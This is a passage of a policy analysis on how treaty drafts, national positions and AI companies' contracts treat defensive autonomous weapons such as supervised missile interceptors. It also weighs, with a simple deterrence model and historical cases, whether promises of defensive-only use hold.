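The Pentagon can rewrite its exemption for defensive weapons whenever it chooses. A treaty would be harder to change and would bind every country that joined it. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention's restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons, and its wording would determine whether it restricted guns like the Phalanx.

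The members decide by consensus. Nobody votes, and a text passes unless a country openly objects, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a report from the Korean news site OhmyNews. The members banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, but the process worked less well for landmines. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that countries frustrated by the delay wrote the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process.

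### Where a missile interceptor falls

Most proposals on autonomous weapons would ban those that nobody could use lawfully or ethically and regulate the rest. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles would normally be regulated, not banned. Each proposal's clause about stopping the weapon determines how secure that status is.

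The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed the most demanding clause. In May 2021, it recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that are designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of limits on the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which troops may use them. It also called for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

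An interceptor that fires only at missiles fits this scheme well, while a sentry gun that fires automatically at people would be illegal even if it guarded a border. The ICRC suggested allowing only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles. A fishing boat packed with explosives becomes a military objective only through its use, so a ship's gun could fire automatically at a missile but not at the boat, even if either would sink the ship. Commercial drones rigged with grenades, which are among the main targets of the new anti-drone guns, raise the same problem. The ICRC (2026) nevertheless asked for this restriction again in August, along with the ban on targeting people.

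The word "timely" is hard to apply even to missile defence. In the earlier example of a close-range gun, the operator had three seconds to stop an engagement against a supersonic missile. A strict reading would rule the gun out, because three seconds is too short for effective supervision, while a reading lenient enough to allow it would allow almost any weapon with a stop button. The ICRC's best answer is that its limits work in combination, so a gun that fires only at fast, low objects far from civilians depends less on its supervisor.

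China's clause is much easier to satisfy. Its 2022 working paper lists five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, "there is no way to terminate the device" once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, in which case the ban would cover almost nothing. A weapon with a stop button would fall outside the ban even if the button worked too slowly to save anyone, because people could still terminate the weapon. Even the Harpy, which its maker advertised as having no operator after launch, would be allowed because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

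The Chinese paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which humans can suspend "at any time". Taken literally, this is a strict requirement, since nobody can suspend a bullet or a fire-and-forget missile once it has been fired. Some ordinary interceptors therefore seem to be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the paper's definitions.

In 2023 the United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, submitted draft articles that apply the existing law of war to autonomous weapons. They would prohibit weapons designed to attack civilians, for example, and require that users be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as the law demands. Their list of possible precautions includes mechanisms that make a weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, but they do not require that an operator be able to stop it. An interceptor would be lawful under these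 articles if its crew could use it in accordance with the law of war, even if no one could veto a shot.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a treaty by 2026. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty would ban weapons that work "without human control or oversight" and that nobody can use in compliance with the law of war. The ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions, so a weapon with any real oversight would fall outside it. The quoted phrase does not specify how much time or information the overseer needs.

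### The expert group's text

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses the central paragraph, which describes a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

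A supervised weapon fits this description because it can do all of this without intervention, even if an operator is able to intervene, so the veto does not take it out of the regulated class. The reference to loss of life also covers missile defences whose guns or interceptors can bring down a piloted aircraft. Although nobody is on board a missile, these weapons are capable of killing, whatever their crews intend to shoot at.

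Calling a weapon defensive does not take it outside the description either. Shortly before the adoption, the chair said for the record that the description does not depend on a system's primary function or on "the purpose for which a system was designed". The group had considered and rejected proposals to include such criteria, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The chair's statement is good evidence of what the group meant, but it is not part of the agreed text, and later negotiators could decide otherwise.

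The description excludes weapons that attack a target or "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. OhmyNews reports that Pakistan, Brazil, the ICRC and others wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan feared that "specific group" could mean everyone who matches a profile, such as people in uniform, so that a machine choosing among them would escape regulation. The chair recorded a narrower meaning, a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. On that reading, the text does not cover a weapon that attacks only a raid that an officer has approved as a target, but it does cover one that fires at anything matching a rule set in advance.

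Networked defences are harder to fit into the treaty proposals. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the adopted text covers components "operating together". EJIL: Talk! argues that the new wording could include a changing set of sensors and computers, some of which are not weapons. It might then be unclear what an operator must be able to switch off. Turning off one launcher would not help much if the network passed the target to another.

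The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, says states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms that make them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon could satisfy this clause without any operator, for instance by shutting itself down after an hour. That would limit how long a faulty gun kept firing, but it would not prevent the gun from firing at the first aircraft it mistook for a missile.

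The same draft has other measures that suit a fixed air defence better. They would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. A limit on the number of engagements could cause problems in a saturation attack, when a ship may need to fire at every missile that arrives. But the draft lists these as measures that states "should" take, so a navy could set the limit high.

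| Proposal | Clause on stopping the weapon | Supervised missile interceptor | Would a veto that is always too slow satisfy the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | "timely intervention and deactivation" | Allowed within limits | No |
| China, 2022 | Unacceptable if there is "no way to terminate the device" | Not banned | Yes, it would avoid the ban |
| United States and partners, 2023 | Self-deactivation among possible precautions | Allowed if its use is lawful | No veto needed |
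| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Allowed within limits | No, but a self-destruct mechanism would do instead |

The group changed several provisions before adopting its report, so the draft is only a guide to the final wording. In comments on the version before the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended keeping the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Afterwards, it complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

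These deletions matter for supervision because an operator who cannot predict or explain a machine's behaviour has little basis for a veto. The draft also banned weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC's full working paper (2026) had treated the predictability and explainability requirements as part of what would make that ban work in practice.

### Meaningful human control

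Campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that the people who use a weapon must understand what it is likely to do in the circumstances, be able to limit and stop it, and answer for the results. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out an operator who has a button but lacks the time or information to decide whether to press it.

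The expert group's drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked members whether this meant that the law always required human judgement when a weapon selects and engages a target, or that people could sometimes exercise it less directly, before the weapon started to select targets. Supervised interceptors depend heavily on the second reading, because their crews make most of their real choices before the attack.

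In the final session, states disagreed over word order. The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control and human judgement". Egypt objected that if control came first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. OhmyNews reports that the American order prevailed, but that Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence: "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". People must use this judgement to decide which measures the law of war requires, and then carry them out. This partly answers Egypt's objection, because a commander could not just point to the gun's stop button and would also have to consider, for example, whether airliners use the area.

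Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single level of human control for all weapons. They would require the stricter levels by default, because people cannot be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow less control only for exceptions they had listed in an international agreement. The main candidates are defensive systems against incoming munitions, for which Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a human supervisor with a veto.

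Under each exception, a human would still have to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

A gun that fires only at missiles does well on two of these functions. The commander who switched it on can answer for that decision, and destroying a missile is not a decision to kill anyone. The gun does worse on the first function because a supervisor with three seconds to intervene is a poor fail-safe, so protection has to come mainly from limits that people set beforehand. If the gun mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the third function fails as well, because the machine has made a decision about lives that no one meant to leave to it. The argument for lighter control therefore depends on that mistake being rare, so a treaty exception should specify where crews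 may use the gun as well as what it may shoot at.

### Should a treaty exempt defensive weapons?

A treaty could exempt defensive weapons fully or partially. A full carve-out would leave them outside the treaty. A partial one, like Amoroso and Tamburrini's, would keep them under the treaty but allow a lower level of human control. People who argue about "the carve-out" do not always make clear which they mean, and the case for the partial version is much stronger.

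Supporters point out that missile defences save lives and have been used for decades. Even critics of autonomous weapons recognise that these systems are easier to control than newer ones. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that the user is in the same place as the weapon and can switch it off if the surroundings change. Older systems also detect simple targets, such as projectiles in the sky, so the operator can understand what might trigger them. Supporters could add that navies will not give up guns that protect their crews, and that a treaty requiring this would lose the support of the countries with the most such weapons.

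These are good reasons not to ban missile defences, but none of the four proposals in the table would ban them. The expert group's draft bans weapons that nobody can use lawfully, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It would not ban a Phalanx used far from civilian traffic, but would mainly require its owners to test it, train its operators, review its legality and limit its use. Patriot's history suggests that defensive systems need these measures, so exempting such systems entirely would remove useful duties.

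Critics fear that a nominal veto could exempt almost any weapon from a ban. The objection holds for the Chinese criteria, under which a stop button of any quality is enough for exemption. It is weaker against the ICRC's position, which requires effective supervision and timely intervention, although the ICRC has never stated how many seconds "timely" means. It does not apply to the American articles, under which a weapon needs no veto to be lawful. Under the expert group's text, a weapon whose operator has a veto is still regulated, but the weak deactivation clause could leave that operator with little real power.

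They also fear that governments will call all sorts of weapons defensive. Governments have little opportunity to do this yet, because none of the four texts exempts weapons for having a defensive purpose, and the expert group expressly declined to add such an exemption. But negotiators could still add one, since the December draft left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and the chair and Türkiye both treated the description in the adopted report as provisional.

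If a treaty exempted "operator-supervised weapons used for defence", a government could apply the exemption to a sentry gun that shoots people near a fence. It could even apply it to a drone that hunts radars to protect the government's bombers, provided that someone could call the drone back. An exemption for "supervised interception of incoming munitions over a limited area" would exclude both. Many air defence forces would resist this narrower wording because it would also exclude automatic fire at piloted aircraft, and an enemy bomber can be as dangerous as a missile. The narrower wording is still the better starting point, because it protects the use with the strongest case and a crew facing a piloted aircraft will often have time to give or refuse consent.

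Some governments want more freedom than a broad carve-out would give them. Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves on the "forms and methods" of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said it understood one of the control measures to permit autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection". It added that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control. This reading is reasonable for a ship's gun with narrow settings, but "self-protection" can also describe a drone that destroys an air defence battery on the way to its target.

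### The votes and the November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations has grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 countries, which called the expert group's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later 76 countries supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belong to the convention and make up about 55% of its members, but a single objection can still block a decision.

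The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions on this subject are not binding. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the six. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution on the subject. The ICRC, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

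The convention's Seventh Review Conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries support binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel are opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines.

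The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. An expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, since the group can write an instrument but any member can still prevent it from becoming law.

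Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports the conference president's explanation that the countries will write the text first and then settle its legal force. They could make all of it binding, none of it, or only some parts. The last option could suit governments with large air defences, because they could accept a binding ban on weapons that are already unlawful and keep the measures on deactivation, area and duration as advice. Supervised interceptors would then be subject to no new binding limits.

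## Whether promises of defensive use hold

None of the main treaty drafts exempts a weapon because its owner calls it defensive, and the Pentagon has already widened its own exemption once. Without a binding rule, other countries have to rely on what governments and manufacturers promise. A government that promises to use a weapon only for defence rules out offensive use, while one that promises to use it primarily for defence leaves room for some. A government that says only that the weapon was designed for defence has not promised to limit its use at all.

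### "Only", "primarily" and "designed for"

A promise to use a weapon only for defence is the easiest to break. Once both sides agree on what "defensive" means, a single attack on a supply truck far from anything the weapon is guarding breaks it. A promise of "primarily" defensive use permits some such attacks, but people who use the word rarely state how many. "Designed for defence" describes the engineers' intentions, so troops can't break that promise by how they later use the weapon. The claim would be false only if the designers had planned for attack, for example by giving a missile-defence gun software that recognises trucks.

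Suppose an army's supervised guns intercept 980 missiles and attack drones in a year and carry out 20 strikes on vehicles that the army went out to find. By number of engagements, 98% of their use is defensive. But if the interceptions killed nobody and each strike killed three people, the strikes caused all 60 deaths.

| Promise | What would break it | Verdict on the 20 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Only defensive | One strike | Broken 20 times |
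| Primarily defensive | Strikes above some share, usually unstated | Kept, if the share is by engagements |
| Designed for defence | Evidence that the designers planned for attack | Irrelevant |

If "primarily" means more than half, the army could have carried out 979 strikes and kept its promise. If it means at least 95%, the limit is 51 strikes. The limit rises with the number of missiles the enemy fires. If the enemy doubles its attacks and the guns stop them all, the army can double its strikes from 20 to 40 and remain at 98%. The people in the trucks had no say in how many missiles were fired.

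The result also depends on the measure. If the guns spent 700 hours guarding bases and 300 hours searching for vehicles, and killed people only during the searches, their use was 70% defensive by time and 0% by deaths. A government that has not specified a measure in advance can later choose the one that makes its use look most defensive.

"Primarily defensive" can still be a fair description of how armed forces have used supervised weapons in the past, which is what Scharre and Horowitz described in 2015. But an accurate description of past use does not commit anyone to the same use in the future.

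### What gives a promise force

A simple model treats a promise as a calculation. Let p be the chance that someone detects a breach, c the cost to the country if they do, and g the country's gain from the breach. The promise holds when

p·c > g.

If the loss from being detected (c) is 40 and the gain from breaking the promise (g) is 10, a 10% chance of detection gives an expected loss of 4, so the promise fails. At 50%, the expected loss is 20 and the promise holds. The break-even chance of detection is 25%.

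Whether leaders keep the promise depends on their own estimates of these numbers, which can change quickly in a war. If the gain from a strike rises from 10 to 25, the promise fails even at a 50% chance of detection. Repeated breaches can also be worthwhile when detection is very likely. If a country carries out 20 strikes, each with a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of detection, the chance that at least one is detected is 88%. If the country is penalised only once, its expected penalty is about 35 and its total gain is 200.

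Another assumption in the model is that nobody falsely accuses a country that has kept its word. If an honest country faces a chance f of a false accusation and the same penalty, the condition for keeping the promise becomes (p − f)·c > g. With p at 50% and f at 30%, the difference in expected penalty is only 8, and the promise fails. Better evidence therefore helps both by exposing breaches and by clearing countries that kept their word.

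Hardware limits reduce what an armed force gains by using a defensive weapon to attack. If a gun's radar can detect only fast objects in the air, pointing the gun at a road achieves little until someone rebuilds the weapon. Software can impose a similar limit, but the force may be able to remove it with an update or a change of settings.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire, are even easier to change, and armed forces often keep them secret. Requiring a senior officer to authorise any strike outside the defensive role is a stronger check because it adds someone who can refuse and who may have to explain the decision later. This check is weaker if that officer is the one who most wants the strike.

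A law makes the consequences of a breach more serious and is harder to change than an order. Inspecting the weapon's logs makes a breach more likely to be detected. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports on the US Senate's draft defence policy act, which would do some of both. The act would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, though such records deter a breach only if someone outside the unit reads them. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would fill part of the gap in the record of wrong engagements.

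The threat of retaliation is the oldest source of restraint, and it can work without a court, but only if the other side can recognise a breach and has some way to respond.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can rarely tell which control mode a weapon is in. A Phalanx fires the same burst whether a sailor presses the button or the gun fires automatically, because the difference is a setting on a console. A very fast reaction suggests automatic fire but doesn't prove it, since an officer may have approved the target a minute earlier. Armed forces also have a good reason to hide the mode, because an enemy who learned that a battery needed an operator's consent to fire on slow aircraft would know to send slow aircraft.

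A dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, shows how hard it is to establish which mode a weapon was operating in, even after an investigation. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use in Libya's civil war against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to an operator. Just Security reports that some analysts took this to mean the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

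A drone that has lost its data link may still be attacking a target that a person chose. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected target groups on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their course and complete the attack after losing the signal. Someone who found the wreckage would know that the drone had been out of contact at the end, but not whether a person had chosen the target before that.

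It is usually easier to tell what a weapon fired at than whether an operator approved the shot. The remains of a missile look different from those of a truck, and the location of an attack may show whether the weapon was guarding anything. A promise to fire automatically only at incoming munitions is therefore easier to check than a promise that an operator always approves the shot. An operator could still hide a violation of the first promise by claiming to have approved a strike that the machine chose.

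### Submarines and the order of 7 December 1941

Four older promises suggest how much detection, cost and gain matter in practice. None of them concerned supervised weapons, and four cases chosen for variety can't establish a general rule.

In 1936 the main naval powers signed a protocol on submarine warfare, and more than 40 countries, including Germany, had accepted it by 1939. The protocol prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

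This rule required submarines to give up surprise, their main advantage. A submarine on the surface is fragile, and a merchant ship can use the warning to call for help or fire a hidden gun. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, apparently by mistake. Germany abandoned the restrictions in stages over the following year.

The United States had gone to war in 1917 partly because of German attacks like these. On 7 December 1941, a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". In his 2009 book *"Execute Against Japan"*, the historian Joel Holwitt traces the decision to planning earlier in 1941.

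Nobody needed inspectors to detect the breach, so p was close to 1. But Japan was already at war with the United States and could do little more to punish it. The gain was very large because Japan depended on ships for oil and other raw materials, and American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

There was little punishment after the war either. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those violations. One reason was that Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the US Navy fought the same way in the Pacific. Evidently, even a promise written into international law, whose breach everyone can see, can fail if the penalty is too small.

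### Gas, and Schelling's argument for clear lines

The restraint on gas in Europe held much better. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, though several countries reserved the right to reply in kind, and the United States had signed but not ratified it. Both sides in the Second World War made large stocks of gas but, apart from a few disputed or minor incidents, did not use it in battle in Europe. The restraint did not extend beyond battle, and Nazi Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

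Fear of retaliation seems to have been an important reason. Winston Churchill warned in May 1942 that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Franklin Roosevelt made a similar threat the following year. German leaders also feared, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents like their own. Gas also had practical drawbacks, since it can slow an attacker's own troops and the wind may blow it back at them.

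States did use gas against victims who could not retaliate. Italy, which had joined the Geneva Protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. This contrast fits the model well, because the rule and the chance of detection were broadly similar, but the expected consequences for the attacker were much less severe.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that the simplicity of the rule also mattered. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that enemies often limit a war by tacit bargaining, in which each side watches what the other does because they can't negotiate freely. They need a line that both will recognise without discussion. "No gas" is such a line, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and the two sides would probably answer those questions differently.

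Schelling considered alternatives such as a rule that allowed only defending forces to use gas. He accepted that these rules might make sense and might even have been better. But an army that saw the enemy use gas in a counterattack would have had to decide whether the enemy was defending itself, and an army under fire is unlikely to give the enemy the benefit of the doubt.

This weakness is worse in a promise of "primarily defensive" use. An army that sees three strikes can't know whether they belong to a permitted 2% or are the start of a campaign. The side making the strikes also has no obvious reason to stop at three. The rule "Never fire automatically at anything except a munition in flight" gives both sides a clearer place to stop, although they may still argue about whether it covers camera drones.

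A single breach can destroy a promise that rests on a clear line. If a country's gun fires on a piloted aircraft after misclassifying it as a missile, the country's enemy may conclude that the promise no longer holds. The country would need to show quickly and convincingly that the shot was a mistake, which is another use for logs.

The submarine rule was partly clear, but its exceptions were open to dispute. If a merchant ship carried a gun and had orders to report submarines by radio, a navy could claim that the ship had already lost its protection. Still, the order of December 1941 did not rely on a disputed exception, so a clearer text would probably not have saved the rule.

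### Japan's exclusively defence-oriented policy

Japan's promise to use force only in self-defence has lasted for decades, but what it permits has changed. Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war. Under what the government calls an exclusively defence-oriented policy, Japan uses force only after an armed attack, and both that force and its weapons must be the minimum necessary for self-defence.

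Japan's government at first set some visible limits on what counted as "minimum necessary". It ruled out intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers. In the 1970s it removed or disabled bombing and aerial refuelling equipment on its F-4 fighters, so that neighbours would have less reason to fear them. These hardware limits were reversible. Japan later restored some of the bombing equipment and received its first tanker aircraft in 2008.

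The largest change came in December 2022, when Japan's government decided to acquire "counterstrike" weapons, which can hit missile sites and other military targets in an enemy's territory. It then ordered 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly about 1,600 kilometres. The government said the decision did not alter its exclusively defence-oriented policy, because Japan would use the weapons only in response to an armed attack and pre-emptive strikes would remain illegal.

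This was only partly a break with earlier policy. The government had already argued in 1956 that the constitution would allow a strike on an enemy's missile bases if there were no other way to stop an attack, but it had chosen not to buy the weapons. The new policy depends on a difficult judgment about when an attack starts, because the government holds that an attack can begin before the first missile lands.

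In 2025 Japan's defence ministry announced plans to station upgraded missiles with a range of about 1,000 kilometres in Kumamoto, from where they could reach the Chinese coast. That October the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said her government would revise the country's main security documents by the end of 2026.

Japan has kept its promise if the promise was only about how it would use its weapons, since its forces have never fought a war. A neighbour who had understood it as a promise not to own weapons that could strike the mainland of Asia would say that Japan has broken it. Japan's leaders had good reasons to reconsider, including North Korean missiles and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the case shows that the model is incomplete, because a government that controls the definition of "defensive" can change the definition and need not weigh the consequences of breaking its promise.

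### Landmines in Korea and Europe

Anti-personnel mines are often defensive, since they lie in the ground until someone sets them off. They also remain there after the war, when farmers may step on them. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 therefore bans them completely, even for guarding a border.

The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, partly because the negotiators refused to exempt mines in Korea. In 2014 the Obama administration nevertheless promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea. Outsiders could check this clear geographical limit much more easily than a promise to use mines mainly for defence.

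The limit was also only a policy. The Trump administration dropped it in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which belongs to the convention. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cancelled the limit again. If that report is right, the executive branch has reversed the rule four times in about 11 years.

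A treaty is harder to leave, but countries can do so. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Finland followed. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention.

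In the model's terms, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised the gain from having mines, and the five countries had no Russian restraint to lose. They still gave public notice and waited six months, as the convention requires, rather than cheat. The delay gives neighbours time to respond before any new mines are laid. A country at war cannot leave this way, because its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the convention does not provide for.

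| Promise | How clear the line was | Cost of crossing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Clear, with disputed exceptions | Low for the United States, already at war with Japan | The US Navy dropped them on its first day of war |
| No battlefield gas in Europe | Very clear | High, because the enemy could reply in kind | It generally held |
| Japan's defence-only policy | Vague: "minimum necessary" | Mainly political, at home and abroad | No war, but steadily fewer limits on weapons |
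| Ban on anti-personnel mines | Very clear | Mainly diplomatic | Most members stayed; five left openly |

Schelling's argument fits Japan and the gas case best. The departures from the mine ban don't refute it, because he never claimed that a clear line would survive every change in the sides' incentives. Because the ban drew a clear line, nobody had to argue about whether Finland was still bound, whereas people can still disagree about whether Japan's policy is exclusively defensive.

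### OpenAI's counter-drone partnership and Pentagon contract

Companies that supply AI to armed forces also make promises. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses in its usage policy until January 2024. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes the Altius drones, to improve systems that defend against drones.

ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) carries the companies' announcement, which describes protecting American and allied personnel from "unmanned drones and other aerial devices". The announcement also lists "legacy manned platforms" among the threats, so the companies did not clearly limit the work to uncrewed targets. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that anti-drone systems were the "initial focus". A promise about an initial focus is even weaker than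 a promise of "primarily" defensive use, because the companies could add any other use later without breaking it.

By 2026 OpenAI's limit on weapons use depended on human control instead of defence. On 28 February it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which describes a contract to provide its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) One of the company's three "red lines" is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Read literally, and with the Pentagon's definition of such weapons, this would forbid using it to direct a supervised gun that shoots down drones.

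The published contract clause is narrower than the red line. It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive doesn't require consent to each shot, so the clause may exclude much less.

OpenAI will also provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved, which it says will let it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. If it is right, p is much higher than under an ordinary usage policy. But software that screens requests may have the same difficulty as an outside observer, because a request to rank radar tracks could look identical whether an operator will review the answer or a launcher will act on it.

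The company also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, which the contract does not allow. This argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a gun that guards a base and is wired to the local network, although a large language model may be too slow or unreliable for that job.

OpenAI says that its contract with the Pentagon refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they exist today, so later changes to them would not loosen the limits. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) reply that this appears to be wrong, given the published wording and long-standing American contract law.

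The wording partly supports them. The clause cites the January 2023 edition of the directive when it requires testing, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, and the rest may be clearer. The question became practical in June, when President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The Pentagon would then lose roughly the advantage that OpenAI's models have over the next best supplier's, and would have the trouble of switching. This would matter less to the Pentagon as more companies offer similar models without similar limits.

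### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disputed the same issue with the Pentagon. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

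According to the court, the restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them through its technology nor see directly how the Pentagon used the AI model. In the model above, p therefore depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's honesty or on leaks. The Pentagon still insisted on removing the restrictions, which suggests that it took them seriously as a legal obligation.

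In a statement of Anthropic's position on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those Ukraine uses, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence. The company had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

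This line depends on human involvement, not on whether a weapon is used for attack or defence. Anthropic would apparently accept a drone that hunts enemy vehicles if a person chose the target, but not an interceptor that worked with no human involvement. A supervised interceptor is harder to classify, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and an operator with a veto is arguably still involved. The refusal is also temporary in principle, because the objection would weaken if tests showed that a later model was reliable enough.

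The Pentagon mainly argued that it, rather than a supplier, should make operational decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

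Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made the point more broadly in April. He wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

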